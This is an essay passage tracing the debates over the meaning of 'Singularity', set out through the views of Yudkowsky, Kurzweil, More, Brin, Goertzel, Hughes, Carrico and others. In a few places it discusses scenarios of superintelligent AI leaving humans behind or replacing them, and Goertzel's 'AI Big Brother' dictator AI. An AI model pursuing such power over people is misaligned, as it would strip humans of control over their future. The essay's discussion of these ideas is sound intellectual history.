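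Yudkowsky exaggerated when he called this ordinary progress, since a century of advances in an hour is not ordinary. But he was right that for Kurzweil the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence does not change the curve of technological progress. That is odd, because Kurzweil fitted the curve to a period when all researchers had human brains. Kurzweil could reply that every earlier stage also brought more powerful tools, and that the acceleration already reflects this. The reply works only if a better researcher affects progress in the same way as a better tool.

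### Three schools

Five years after the SL4 post, Yudkowsky gave a calmer account of the disagreement in *Three Major Singularity Schools* (2007), which separates a core claim from a strong claim in each of three views.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates he names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating Change | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect | Change follows smooth curves, so we can date future technologies fairly precisely | Kurzweil, John Smart and perhaps Alvin Toffler |
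| Event Horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence and make the future different in kind | Nobody can predict anything a smarter mind will do without being as smart | Vinge |
| Intelligence Explosion | Smarter minds can make themselves smarter still, which creates a feedback loop | Each improvement leads on average to more than one further improvement of similar size, up to superintelligence | Good and Yudkowsky |

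The three core claims support one another, since accelerating technology could produce the first smarter mind, that mind could improve itself, and the result could be very strange to us. But the strong claims conflict, as Yudkowsky shows with the example of someone who predicts what computers will be like in 2099 by extending Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. This requires predicting what a greater mind will do, which is impossible on the strong Event Horizon view. It also assumes that progress keeps its old pace, whereas on the strong Intelligence Explosion view progress will speed up once the researchers think as fast as transistors switch.

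The other two schools also contradict each other, though Yudkowsky does not say so explicitly. If the future becomes absolutely unpredictable once smarter-than-human minds exist, we cannot predict that those minds will rapidly become superintelligent.

In 1998, Bostrom separated definitions of the Singularity based on speed, superintelligence and unpredictability. Yudkowsky later added an argument to each, because he thought a definition alone was not worth discussing. His example was the Extropians' FAQ, which placed the Singularity at the moment when technology develops fastest. He asked what was supposed to follow from that.

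The essay also shows that his view of what the word meant had changed. In 2000 he had told *Dr. Dobb's Journal* that the Singularity "really means" the rise of greater-than-human intelligence. In 2007 he attributed the original meaning to Vinge's Event Horizon school and placed himself in a different one. He no longer argued that Kurzweil was misusing the name, but complained that people mixed the three views into "Singularity paste".

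Kurzweil combines these views. He holds the strong claim of Accelerating Change, describes machines that redesign themselves as Good did, and borrows Vinge's comparison to a black hole. In an interview with ACM Ubiquity, he said that we can't easily see past the event horizon of the Singularity, but also predicted that machine intelligence would be billions of times more powerful than ours by the 2040s. These statements are consistent if he means only that seeing past the horizon is hard, and in his book he says he finds it difficult, but not impossible.

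### How the technological meaning won

The technological meaning predates Kurzweil. Ulam's sentence of 1958 was about accelerating technology, and so was the magazine column that Yudkowsky corrected in 2000. Kurzweil added a date, a set of graphs and a very large audience. *The Singularity Is Near* was a best seller, and a documentary of the same name followed. A reader who doubted that machines could ever think could still see from the falling price of computing that technology was advancing. The Singularity Institute had no comparable graph, because nobody had measured progress towards a mind that could improve itself.

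The results for the Singularitarians were mixed. *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity Is Near*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, praises him for bringing transhumanist ideas into mainstream culture. One commenter replied that Kurzweil's writings and public persona were among the main reasons they had long not taken the Singularity seriously, until they read a more sensible version on the blog Overcoming Bias. Another said the same had happened to them.

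Outsiders often assumed that everyone who used the word "Singularity" followed Kurzweil. The science journalist John Horgan interviewed Yudkowsky in 2008 and later admitted that the interview had gone badly because he had mistaken Yudkowsky for one of Kurzweil's disciples.

In 2009 Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis opened Singularity University, which used the word in its technological sense. It was based at NASA's Ames Research Center in Silicon Valley and supported by NASA and technology companies, and it aimed to prepare leaders for the challenges of accelerating change. This came fairly close to what Yudkowsky had asked of Kurzweil in 2002, since it encouraged people to do something about the future, but the students were not there to build a benevolent superintelligence.

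The two camps still worked together. Kurzweil spoke at the Singularity Summit, the conference that the Singularity Institute ran from 2006, and sat on the Institute's board for several years. In December 2012, Singularity University, which was devoted to accelerating change, acquired the Summit. As part of the deal, the Institute, which had been founded to bring about the Singularity, agreed to change its name so that people would stop confusing the two organisations. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in January 2013, while Singularity University kept its name.

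On his website, Yudkowsky says that the term "Singularity" had a much narrower meaning when the Institute began and has since acquired "unsavory connotations". He writes that the kind of Singularity he works on has little to do with Moore's law, and concludes, "So forget the word". He then describes what he cares about without using it, starting from the prospect that technology will create minds smarter than any human.

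He gave more reasons in a second interview with Horgan. Horgan, in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, asked how his vision differed from Kurzweil's, and Yudkowsky answered with a list:

- AI is a software problem, so nobody can time it with Moore's law.
- The first superhuman minds will probably not come from merging people with machines. A century after the first cars, engineers could barely begin to put a robotic exoskeleton on a horse, and a car would still be faster.
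- The first strong AIs will no more copy the brain than the first aeroplanes looked like birds.
- Extending a graph of progress past the point where it predicts smarter-than-human AI makes no sense, because "Smarter-than-human AI breaks your graphs."
- Good outcomes are possible but take hard work, and it is false to tell people that they will come by default.

He added that "Singularity" had become a "suitcase word" with too many incompatible meanings packed into it, and that he had stopped using it.

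The AI systems built since then are evidence for each man's view on one point. Engineers built them with artificial neural networks, a much looser imitation of the brain that researchers had sketched by the 1960s, rather than by scanning the brain and copying its regions, as Kurzweil expected. But these networks became powerful only when computing became cheap enough to train very large ones, so the falling price of computing was a better guide to the timing of AI than Yudkowsky allowed.

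### What people mean by it now

Kurzweil has hardly changed his forecast. *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) keeps 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the Singularity. Its subtitle, *When We Merge with AI*, emphasizes the merger of people and machines more than the curves of technological growth. He still predicted this merger in October 2025, when he accepted an alumni award at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, saying that tiny robots would connect our brains to computers in the 2030s.

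Kurzweil is now credited with ideas that were not his. The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of* says that he later gave Good's 1965 idea of an intelligence explosion the name "the Singularity". Vinge had connected the word with Good's idea more than twenty years before *The Singularity Is Near*, and Kurzweil credits him in that book.

Some writers still use "Singularity" for the arrival of a new kind of mind. Transpolitica applies it to the creation of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with at least as much common sense and general knowledge as a human, because of the effects AGI could have on the world: the first company to build it might become the richest on Earth, the first military power to use it might force the others to surrender, and machines might do nearly all paid work. As in Vinge's account, a mind causes the Singularity, but here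 that mind need only match a human one.

The heads of AI companies use the word more loosely. In January 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, posted a six-word story: "near the singularity; unclear which side." He explained that it might refer to the difficulty of knowing when the critical moment of an AI takeoff happens. That June he opened his essay *The Gentle Singularity* by announcing that we are past the event horizon and that the takeoff has started.

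Altman's essay contains all three of Yudkowsky's schools. The event horizon is Vinge's image, although Altman goes on to predict what AI will do in each of the next few years. The gentleness comes from Kurzweil. Altman describes progress as one smooth exponential curve that looks vertical ahead of us and flat behind us, so the Singularity happens bit by bit and people get used to each wonder. But he also says AI already helps researchers build better AI, which he calls a "larval" form of self-improvement. He adds that progress will obviously be very different if a decade of research takes a year or a month. Here he agrees with Good and Yudkowsky, and it is not clear why the curve should then stay smooth.

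Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, uses "the Singularity" for the idea that superior intelligence would transform the world within seconds or days. He rejects this idea in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (not the university text about Kurzweil with the same title) because experiments, hardware and human institutions all take time. But he thinks powerful AI could fit fifty to a hundred years of progress in biology into five to ten. That could well be a Singularity by Kurzweil's definition, if it changed human life deeply enough.

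## The view that the Singularity is a change in human beings that needs wisdom

Some transhumanists accepted that a Singularity was coming but thought its most important effect would be on people. Max More, the founder of Extropianism, held this view, and the novelist David Brin, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and the Mormon transhumanist Lincoln Cannon each shared part of it. They disagreed about how much AI would matter, but none thought a more intelligent mind would be enough by itself.

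### Max More's three Singularities

More's interest in transhumanism started with human limits, before he paid attention to accelerating technology. He saw people as limited in their wisdom and emotional development as well as in their intellect, senses and bodies. In his early teens he tried to overcome these limits through what he later called "psychic stuff". He gave that up, along with religion, as he learned more science, and concluded that only "science and technology steered by human values" would work.

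When More and Kurzweil published their exchange in 2002, More gave three definitions of the Singularity.

One was a prediction horizon, a time beyond which we can say nothing useful about the future. Many people put it at a fixed date, around 2035. Max More pointed out that it could also move. If someone could see thirty years ahead in 2000 but only twenty in 2020, their horizon would have moved from 2030 to 2040, and they would never reach it.

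Another was the AI Singularity, which More also named after the roboticist Hans Moravec. In this scenario, human-level AI leads immediately to superintelligent AI, which leaves humans behind. Humans have no guaranteed place in this future, although in happier versions the AIs upload people and raise them to their own level. Moravec was relaxed about the unhappier versions. Goertzel's *The Extropian Creed* quotes an interview in which Moravec said it doesn't matter what people do, because they will be left behind "like the second stage of a rocket".

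More expected a surge instead of either of these. Technology would keep accelerating and transform human life quickly but without a sudden jump, and the rate of change need not come near infinity. This is mathematically possible even for very fast growth, since *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity at a finite date. By the end of the surge, people would no longer age, would be superintelligent, and could reshape their own bodies, intellects and emotions.

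He called this a Singularity because the transition would be very short by historical standards and because life after it would be largely or completely incomprehensible to people as they are now. He had used the word more strictly in 1998, when he wrote in his comment on Vinge that he expected "a Surge, not a Singularity".

In a surge, people can be at different stages at the same time, and one person can change in some ways sooner than in others. Max More thought it fairly likely that people would stop ageing before they became superintelligent.

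More called superintelligence "a central aspect and driver" of the Singularity. He granted that a single runaway AI was possible, but thought superintelligence was more likely to come from computer networks waking up together with their users, or from increasingly close links between people and computers. Vinge had listed both routes. The Singularitarians needed only one superintelligent mind, while More was describing what would happen to human beings.

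Change in stages has an advantage if people need wisdom to handle it. If the first users of a drug that alters the emotions become reckless, other people can see this and refuse the drug. Nobody would have that chance if a mind jumped straight to superintelligence.

It is less clear how human values would guide the surge, since people who can reshape their emotions can also change what they care about. In Yudkowsky's example, Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill. A cruel man might likewise refuse a pill that would make him kind, and use his new abilities to become better at being cruel. More's scheme therefore needs most people to have decent values before the surge begins, or some way to restrain those who don't.

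### Waiting to be saved

More expected the posthuman Singularity no earlier than 2020 and probably no later than 2100, and his best guess was around the middle of the century. He expected computers to match the brain's raw power by about 2030 but was not convinced that superhuman intelligence would follow immediately. He also thought that forecasters ignored politics, culture and psychology. He noted that businesses had used computers for decades before the effect on productivity became visible in the mid-1990s, because companies first had to reorganise their work.

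People could also prevent the Singularity through biological warfare or a cultural revolt against change. Reaching it would take a great deal of hard work, intelligence and determination, and "some wisdom and luck".

This was why More worried about people he called Passive Singularitarians, who treat the Singularity as salvation that other people's work will bring them. He compared their hope to the Christian belief in a Rapture that carries the saved to a better place. He thought the danger was greatest when people gave the Singularity a specific date and regarded it as inevitable. He already saw something similar among advocates of life extension, a distressing number of whom apparently did not exercise or eat well because they expected medicine to cure ageing before they died.

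He even criticised Vinge, whom he admired, for writing that the Singularity would throw away all the previous rules, perhaps in the blink of an eye. More thought this came dangerously close to encouraging belief in a "Future Rapture". Kurzweil replied that the longing for salvation might not be irrational, and that perhaps we have it in order to anticipate the Singularity.

Yudkowsky's principle of Activism also excluded people who only waited for the Singularity, but More objected that they gave up responsibility for their own lives as well as for the future. Someone who studies, keeps fit and thinks critically, but does nothing to advance AI, would do much of what More asked without meeting any of Yudkowsky's requirements.

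### Wisdom as a condition of survival

Brin went further and argued that a society without enough wisdom would not survive long enough to reach a Singularity. In 1998, Hanson invited Brin and others to comment on Vinge's idea. Brin observed that the means of mass destruction, from atomic bombs to germ warfare, were "democratizing", meaning spreading quickly among nations, groups and individuals. He wrote that "we're all doomed" unless sanity and wisdom also expanded rapidly.

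The spread of such weapons matters because the risk grows with the number of owners. Suppose each owner has a 1 per cent chance of using the weapon in a given decade, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them uses it is just under 10 per cent with ten owners and over 99.99 per cent with a thousand. Disaster is then almost certain, even though no individual has become any worse, unless people become far less likely to use the weapons or far better at stopping one another.

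Brin mostly meant the second remedy. He thought that science, justice, democracy and free markets depend on people holding one another accountable, which requires information to flow openly. He argued that a world like the one in the film *Blade Runner*, with enormous technology and no matching accountability, could not sustain itself. He valued the Western habit of suspecting authority, but warned that too much suspicion could break a society apart. Wisdom in this sense belongs to institutions as much as to individuals, and people can gain more of it without changing their brains.

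The Singularitarians originally argued that humanity would get a better mind first and then rely on it for wisdom. Brin thought people would need wisdom first, to survive long enough to get that mind.

His argument shows that we need more wisdom, but not that we will get it. He offered some evidence that we will, saying that education and good sense in the West had never been higher. But he also said he believed in a coming Singularity because the alternative was "simply too awful to accept", which is a reason to work for it rather than to expect it. Accountability also works badly on anyone willing to die in the attack.

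Others have since made the same diagnosis. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, writes that a deeper understanding of the world gives us ever more power to improve and to damage it. He thinks the central problem of the century is how civilisation and technology develop together. Mindplex's *Against Contractionism* predicts that technology will give billions of people vast new power within a few decades, and argues that the outcome will depend on transhumanist vision, politics and education. Brin's remedy of mutual accountability is less demanding because it does not require people to share a philosophy.

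Yudkowsky's argument for hurrying to build a superintelligence had started from the same danger. Both remedies fail if they arrive too late.

### Goertzel's Transcension

Goertzel (2004), in *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, separated the change in minds from the speed of technology. He used "Transcension" to mean a fundamental change in the nature of life and mind that technology brings about. He borrowed the word from a novel by Damien Broderick and the writings of the futurist John Smart. A Singularity is a Transcension that comes from extremely fast progress. Goertzel thought a Singularity was very likely, but that a Transcension could also follow from slow, steady progress. He added that if the Transcension were 10,000 years away, there would be no need to worry about it now.

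He regarded the technologies "mainly as enablers". He thought it mattered more that the way humans experience the world and live together might be only an intermediate stage, like the lives of our ancestors before language and rational thought.

Goertzel nevertheless expected AI to be the main driver of the Transcension, because AI would make the other inventions. This put him closer to Yudkowsky than to More. But he wanted to address the question of a good outcome beforehand. In 2000 he had complained that the Extropians' talk of benevolence seemed "oddly understated", and in 2004 he tried to say what a good Transcension would be.

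He built his answer in three steps:

1. Maximise happiness. The trouble is that the universe might end up as a single wave of pleasure, with no minds or lives of the kind we know.
2. Maximise happiness and growth, where growth means more patterns, and more complex ones. This rules out an unchanging bliss. But humans are far from maximally happy, so a superintelligence might well replace us.
3. Maximise happiness, growth and choice, so that beings can decide their own futures, even if they choose to be unhappy or to stagnate.

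Goertzel called the result Voluntary Joyous Growth. He acknowledged that the three aims can conflict and need weights, and that choice is not an absolute right. When two beings want incompatible things, the principle favours the one whose choice leads to more happiness and growth in the universe. This gives humans weak protection, because if a superintelligence wanted to turn the Earth into a computer full of joyful minds and we wanted to go on living here, it could claim that its choice would lead to more of both.

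He also thought that reason alone could not choose the principle. Reason draws conclusions from premises, and ethics at its most abstract is about which premises to start from. If he was right, people have to make that choice themselves or leave it to whatever values an AI happens to have.

Goertzel saw two strong options for what to build. "AI Buddha" would follow some version of Voluntary Joyous Growth and improve itself until it was vastly superintelligent. "AI Big Brother" would be a dictator whose main goal was stability, and it would keep the peace and stop anyone from creating dangerous technology. He tentatively preferred AI Buddha, but wanted much more research on primitive AIs before anyone decided. AI Big Brother would deal with the danger that worried Brin without making anyone wiser, but its builders would need very good judgement because nobody could easily remove it.

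### Cannon's four reasons

Cannon found that when he mentioned Moore's law with enthusiasm, people assumed he was a Singularitarian. In *4 Reasons I Don't Identify as a Singularitarian*, he explained why he was only a transhumanist:

- Some people associate the label with the belief that the Singularity will be purely good, but it could bring horror as well as wonder.
- Some associate it with fatalism. Cannon thought nobody could be certain that our choices make no difference, and that we may need to believe they do in order to act well.
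- Some associate it with indifference to whether humans have a place in the future, which he considered immoral. He wanted people to develop AI, but not at the expense of human intelligence.
- The word is cumbersome.

The first two reasons don't apply to Yudkowsky's *Principles*, which required action but not optimism. The charge of indifference fits what he wrote in 1999 much better than his 2004 design, which started from what humanity would want.

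Cannon's deeper disagreement is over what the Singularity is. He defines it as a time when technology changes too fast for people with our present intelligence to predict or control. He suggests that experiencing it might be a failure, because it would show we had been unable to stay "in the driver's seat". If people enhanced themselves quickly enough to keep control, Yudkowsky would say they had brought about the Singularity, while Cannon could say they had avoided it.

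### Whether people can grow wiser in time

Singularitarians reply that making humans wiser could take too long. If surgery to enhance intelligence had to begin in infancy, as Yudkowsky thought in 1998, it would take about twenty years to find out what kind of adults the first enhanced children became, and another twenty to act on what was learned. Goertzel reports that Yudkowsky thought a self-modifying AI would most likely go from near-human to superhuman intelligence within hours or minutes. If this happened while the children were still at school, the AI's goals might determine the future before any wisdom the children later acquired could affect it.

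The reply assumes that AI will become capable of self-improvement before people do, and that the first self-improving mind will gain an advantage nobody could later undo. Max More doubted both assumptions. The reply does not depend on the AI improving itself within hours or minutes, since one that took five years would still be well ahead.

So far, the evidence supports the Singularitarians on the first point. In Imagining the Digital Future's *The Essays*, John Smart cites OpenAI's February 2026 announcement that a version of its GPT-5.3-Codex model had debugged its own training and contributed to its own design. He concludes that machines have begun to improve themselves. Nobody has a comparable method for improving human brains. Max More was partly right about the route, because people now do much of their thinking with computers, but the added capability doesn't necessarily make them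 wiser.

There is also some evidence that wisdom is falling behind. Jack Clark (2026), in *Import AI 458*, writes that many actors in many countries are developing powerful technology "at breakneck speed", while commercial and geopolitical rivalries overshadow the question of what the technology means for the species. Clark co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies in the race. Brin's kind of wisdom would address this problem better than More's. A company whose staff all see the danger may still hurry if it expects its rivals to continue. Making each person calmer or cleverer would not change that, but an agreement that the rivals could check might.

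The Singularitarian reply is therefore a strong objection to waiting for enhanced people, but it makes human wisdom more urgent. If the first self-improving mind may settle the outcome, the people who build it and the governments that could stop them need good judgement before it is built, and they will have to manage without enhancement.

### What More says now

More has kept his view of the surge but become less attached to the word "Singularity". In 33rd Square's *Max More On Transhumanism And The Singularity* (2012), he called the idea "a little bit too 'singular'", because it seems to assume that many technologies will take off together and at the same pace. He thought a surge might slow or trail off, and that there might be a series of them.

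More began a series on the subject in his newsletter, *Extropic Thoughts*, in 2025. According to his summary in Reletter's directory entry for the newsletter, More's two main points in the June instalment, "Putting Brakes on the Singularity", are that economic and other non-technical factors will slow the practical effects of AI, and that we should question the idea that superintelligence will follow immediately from human-level AI. He had made both points in 1998.

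In August More published "The Non-Singular Singularity", which distinguishes the meanings of the word. He asks whether we should expect an intelligence explosion once human-level AI exists, and whether we can keep accelerating change while avoiding both the explosion and a prediction horizon. He had forecast the surge in 2002, and here he also treats it as something people might be able to choose.

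This choice would be hard to carry out, because an AI that speeds up medical research can also speed up AI research. More does not favour a pause. In a later post he rejects two analogies that people use to argue for a pause: the fear that the first nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and the ban on CFCs, the gases that damaged the ozone layer. He argues that those cases involved small, controllable systems and risks that people could quantify, whereas AI is global, diffuse and uncertain. His argument may show that a pause would be difficult, but it doesn't make an intelligence explosion easier to avoid.

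One reader of the August post questioned whether change was accelerating, writing that American productivity grew by 110 per cent between 1950 and 1985 but by only 79 per cent between 1985 and 2020. In reply, More agreed that recent decades did little to support the idea of the Singularity as a smooth exponential, and said he had seen no sign yet of AI speeding up economic growth. But he pointed out that many enthusiasts expect a break in the trend, which slow growth in the past cannot rule out.

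In January 2026, More debated AI with Yudkowsky and two other veterans of the Extropians list, Anders Sandberg and Natasha Vita-More. According to Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), More stressed the risk of not using human-level AI, since it could help to cure ageing, which will otherwise kill everyone now alive. Yudkowsky, who had made much the same case for haste in 2000, now argued for a treaty under which the United States and China would be prepared to bomb data centres in countries that did not comply.

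The debaters also returned to the hope that people might change along with their machines. One suggestion was that if nobody can align powerful AI, it may be safer to augment our own brains, but Yudkowsky was sceptical. Vita-More said "We're not aligned" about the four of them, whom she described as good people who had known each other for decades.

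## The view that the Singularity is a belief system, and whether its critics should separate it from transhumanism

Yudkowsky, Kurzweil and More disagreed about what the Singularity is, but they all took seriously the possibility that it might happen. Many critics see their disagreement as a dispute within a faith or an ideology, and think outsiders learn more by asking why people believe in the Singularity at all than by asking how to define it.

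### Hughes's techno-Rapture and Yudkowsky's reply

James Hughes, a sociologist and transhumanist, made this argument in *The Politics of Transhumanism*, where his main target was libertarianism. In his abstract, he traced transhumanism to the culture of affluent white American men on the Internet and urged the movement to accept democratic politics and regulation so it could reach a larger public. He used the Singularity to explain why the Extropians paid so little attention to the dangers of new technology.

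In the version that Yudkowsky read in January 2002, Hughes wrote that the idea of the Singularity came from "the transcultural millenarian impulse", the ancient hope that the present order will soon end and a perfect one replace it. He called the Singularity a "techno-Rapture" for secular technology enthusiasts who felt alienated and had little power. He argued that it appealed to libertarians because, like the Second Coming, it would come without collective action. It would raise up the technically skilled and probably wipe out everyone else, so the best protection was to keep up with technology and become posthuman.

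Yudkowsky replied on the Extropians list on 6 January that Singularitarians gave specific technical reasons for their beliefs, and that a critic had to show those reasons were inadequate before explaining the beliefs by religious fervour. He added that people told stories about winged angels long before the Wright brothers, and the stories did not stop the aeroplane from flying. He had looked up Hughes's source, an essay on technological millenarianism by John Bozeman, and found that it mentioned the Singularity only in passing and gave no evidence of a religious origin.

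On collective action, he pointed out that the Singularity Institute existed to act. To rebut the charge that Singularitarians expected only an elite to survive, he cited the institute's literature and the Singularitarian Principles. He also complained that Hughes was attacking the wrong people. The Singularity's supporters were a separate interest group within transhumanism that included Ben Goertzel and the writer Damien Broderick, neither of whom was a libertarian of the kind Hughes objected to. Hughes's own essay praised Broderick for proposing a guaranteed income for everyone.

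In a reply that Yudkowsky quoted the next day, Hughes conceded that he had not studied the Institute's work, because he had seen no political programme in it. He said that "millennial" was a sociological description rather than an insult, and that he had such longings himself. He then distinguished premillennialists, who expect most people to perish while a chosen few are saved, from postmillennialists, who believe they must build the perfect world by hard work, and he put Yudkowsky in the second group. Yudkowsky rejected the compliment, since the essay had plainly used "millennial" to explain beliefs that Hughes considered false and harmful.

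### What survived the exchange

Yudkowsky was right that explaining why people hold a belief does not show that the belief is false. Hughes partly accepted this in his March 2002 revision, *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0* (Hughes, 2002). He wrote that belief in the Singularity was "uniquely grounded in rational, scientific argument" among millenarian movements, and he now attributed only part of its popularity to the appeal of apocalypse and redemption. That appeal can explain some of the belief's popularity even if every technical argument for the Singularity is sound.

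But Yudkowsky asked for too much if he meant that critics must ignore motives until they have refuted the arguments. In 2002 nobody could test whether an AI would improve itself rapidly. When evidence is that thin, people's hopes and fears tend to shape what they believe, so it is useful to know what those hopes and fears are.

The charge of inaction did not apply to the Institute, though it fitted the passive believers whom Max More also criticised. But the action Hughes wanted was democratic politics, and Yudkowsky told him that human politics were "a temporary means to a transhuman end". A few researchers building a mind on everyone's behalf are acting, but the public has no part in their work. Hughes's criticism held until the Institute's successor began to campaign for an international agreement.

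Yudkowsky's claim that his supporters were a separate group is more convincing about their politics than about their beliefs. Hughes's revision cited a poll of Extropians from February and March 2002, in which 56 per cent called themselves libertarians or anarchists. Only 21 per cent expected no great "breakthrough or shakeup", and respondents' average date for one was 2017. Expecting something like a Singularity was therefore normal among the Extropians, from whom Yudkowsky wanted to distinguish his group. But the question covered anything that would radically reshape humanity's future, including a medical breakthrough, so the poll does not show how many expected greater-than-human intelligence.

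The poll's income figures also don't entirely fit the description of the group as powerless. According to a note in *The Politics of Transhumanism*, 30 per cent of respondents earned less than $10,000 a year and 24 per cent earned $100,000 or more. Hughes presumed that many of the low earners were students.

He kept the charge that the Singularity would save an elite, and supported it with Moravec's remark that people would be left behind like the second stage of a rocket. The remark is weak support because Moravec was an Extropian, not a spokesman for the Institute, and he made no exception for people who were good with computers.

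Some people on the list resented the essay, but Sandberg called it important even though he disagreed with its conclusions. He thought transhumanists needed to discuss their ideology more formally than they could in a mailing-list thread.

### From a charge of faith to a charge of bias

Hughes spoke at the Singularity Institute's Summit in September 2007. In *Waiting for the Great Leap…Forward?*, Hughes (2007) agreed with most Singularitarians that human-level AI was likely and dangerous. He admitted that he had believed this since he was about twelve, and thought many in the audience believed it "for not entirely rational reasons". He wanted people to notice the biases that the millennial impulse can produce, though he no longer objected to the impulse itself.

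As an example, Hughes described a conversation he said he kept having, in which a Singularitarian would grant that the Singularity might be a catastrophe but still want to proceed at full speed because the AI was going to be friendly. Comparing this with attitudes to nuclear war, he argued that people who worry about nuclear war and work for arms control are dealing seriously with a risk, unlike people who are always certain it will happen or who expect "three guys in their shorts" in a computer laboratory to solve the world's problems.

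This is a better criticism than the one he made in 2002, because we can check whether believers change their plans when they learn of a danger. Yudkowsky failed this test in 1998, when his estimates of the danger made almost no difference to his plans, but passed it later, when he turned against the race to build superintelligence.

In *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-millennial Imagination, 1626–2030*, published in the journal *Zygon* in 2012, Hughes argued that transhumanism as a whole expresses ancient hopes for a transformed body and society. People expressed these hopes through religion and magic before the Enlightenment, and many transferred them to science afterwards. On this account, transhumanists and Singularitarians share a religious ancestry with many other modern people, including Marxists.

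He nevertheless thought the two had diverged. The World Transhumanist Association had dropped the Extropians' talk of an imminent break with the existing order, and was then outflanked by "a millennialist spinoff sect, the Singularitarians". He wrote that most Singularitarians, but only a minority of transhumanists, expected the Singularity by 2050. In a 2007 survey of the association's members, more than nine in ten expected progress to come from human accomplishment rather than divine intervention.

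The article makes two criticisms that apply to different people. The first is that Singularitarians treat technology as beyond human control, much as believers treat prophecy. This describes Kurzweil, who thought the technological trends he charted would continue through wars and depressions. The second is that the Singularity Institute was "messianic" because it hoped to protect humanity by building a benevolent machine god. But the Institute thought the outcome depended on what its programmers did, so the first criticism does not apply to it. Hughes called the project magical thinking. His comparison with religion does not establish this, because it depends on whether anyone can build such an AI.

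Some believers welcome the comparison to religion. The Mormon Transhumanist Association draws explicit parallels between the Singularity and the Mormon Day of Transfiguration, when people's bodies are to be changed. Kurzweil included a joking picture of himself as a street prophet in *The Singularity Is Near*.

### Horgan and Treder

John Horgan, the science journalist who interviewed Yudkowsky in 2008, published "The Consciousness Conundrum" in *IEEE Spectrum* that June. He described the Singularity as a religious vision rather than a scientific one, but unlike Hughes in 2002, he began with the technical claims. Neuroscientists had not worked out the neural code, the rules by which electrical pulses in the brain become perceptions, memories and decisions. Without it, Horgan argued, nobody could copy a mind into a computer or closely connect a brain to one. He thought scientists and engineers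 should work on problems such as poverty and climate change instead of indulging in escapism.

Horgan's argument is still strong against uploading but weak against AI that does not copy a brain. Yudkowsky expected this kind of AI, and engineers have since built it without deciphering the neural code.

Mike Treder was a transhumanist and a former managing director of the IEET, the institute that Hughes and Bostrom founded. In *Singing the Singularity*, Treder (2009) objected to a definition of Singularitarianism as the belief that the Singularity is "possible and desirable". He thought it imprudent to call an event desirable when its own advocates admitted how uncertain its effects were. He found it worse that some of them claimed to know how to make it friendly, because this suggested that a few very clever people should settle the world's problems while democrats and regulators kept out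 of the way. He also worried that people who expect a superintelligence to end poverty and disease soon have an excuse to neglect these problems now.

Treder thought a Singularity, in the sense of some break driven by intelligence, would probably come before the end of the century, and that people should try to influence it. He disagreed with the Institute about who should do this and how much control they could hope for.

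One commenter objected that Treder had used a definition Yudkowsky wrote ten years earlier and had since disowned. The commenter also saw a contradiction in accusing the same people of assuming that the Singularity would be good and of arrogantly claiming that careful work could make it good. The second objection is fair in the Institute's case, since there would be no need to work on making the Singularity good if it were bound to be good.

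Hughes joined the discussion and answered that far more people had learned about the Singularity from Kurzweil than from the Institute. He compared supporters of the Institute complaining that a critic had ignored their subtler views to Rosicrucians complaining that Richard Dawkins had left them out of his attack on Christianity. This justifies criticising the popular version but not attributing it to Yudkowsky, which a critic who says "Singularitarians" without further explanation is likely to do.

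### Carrico's critique of superlative technology

Dale Carrico, who taught rhetoric at Berkeley, went further than any of these critics. In *Democracy at the Transhumapalooza* (2007), he described some transhumanists as amiable science-fiction enthusiasts and counted Hughes as a friend. But he thought many others practised what he called superlative technology discourse, inflating ordinary problems into promises of transcendence. By the time he wrote *James Hughes Flogs for Robot Cult* (2009), he dismissed Hughes's democratic transhumanism as "a presumably more progressive Robot Cult".

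Carrico (2013), in *Futurological Discourses and Posthuman Terrains*, explains how the inflation works. Each of the traditional attributes of God reappears as a technological goal:

| Ordinary problem | Inflated goal | Attribute of God |
|---|---|---|
| Secure networks and usable software | Superintelligence, including Friendly AI | Knowing everything |
| Medical research and access to health care | "Supercapacitation", including very long life and uploading | Being all-powerful |
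| Public welfare | Superabundance, for example through nanotechnology | Being perfectly good |

Carrico's point is political. Public debate about health care has to settle who gets treatment and who pays, but those questions seem hardly worth asking if medicine is about to abolish death. He made the same complaint about the word "technology". He argued that "technology" in general cannot accelerate because there are only particular technologies, some advancing and others stalling, each with winners and losers. In his view, people who talk as if technology in general were accelerating are presenting political choices as destiny.

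The last argument is a serious problem for Kurzweil, whose law depends on technology having an overall pace. It has little force against the Singularitarians' definition, since a greater-than-human mind could exist even if most other technologies stopped advancing. Carrico had a separate objection to the Singularitarians, which was that champions of AI have a narrow idea of intelligence that leaves out its social and bodily side. He also compared expecting Moore's law to produce a superintelligence with expecting one from a growing pile of abacuses. That comparison is less convincing now, because AI has since owed much of its progress to cheaper computing.

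Carrico's parallel with God is looser than it looks, because abundance is not the same as goodness. A cruel ruler could preside over plenty. Friendly AI would be a closer match for perfect goodness, but Carrico classes it under knowledge. His scheme also separates the movements he wanted to treat together, since the Singularitarians worked for superintelligence, while most transhumanists wanted longer life and greater abilities for themselves. Someone could inflate one of these aims without inflating the other.

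### The TESCREAL bundle

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres revived the argument in 2023 with a new name. According to Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, they coined the acronym TESCREAL while Torres was editing a series on eugenics for the site. It stands for seven ideologies:

- **transhumanism**;
- **Extropianism**;
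- **Singularitarianism**;
- **cosmism**, a vision of posthuman minds spreading through space;
- **rationalism**, here meaning the community that Yudkowsky founded to improve people's reasoning;
- **effective altruism**, which uses evidence to find the ways of doing the most good;
- **longtermism**, which gives great moral weight to the far future.

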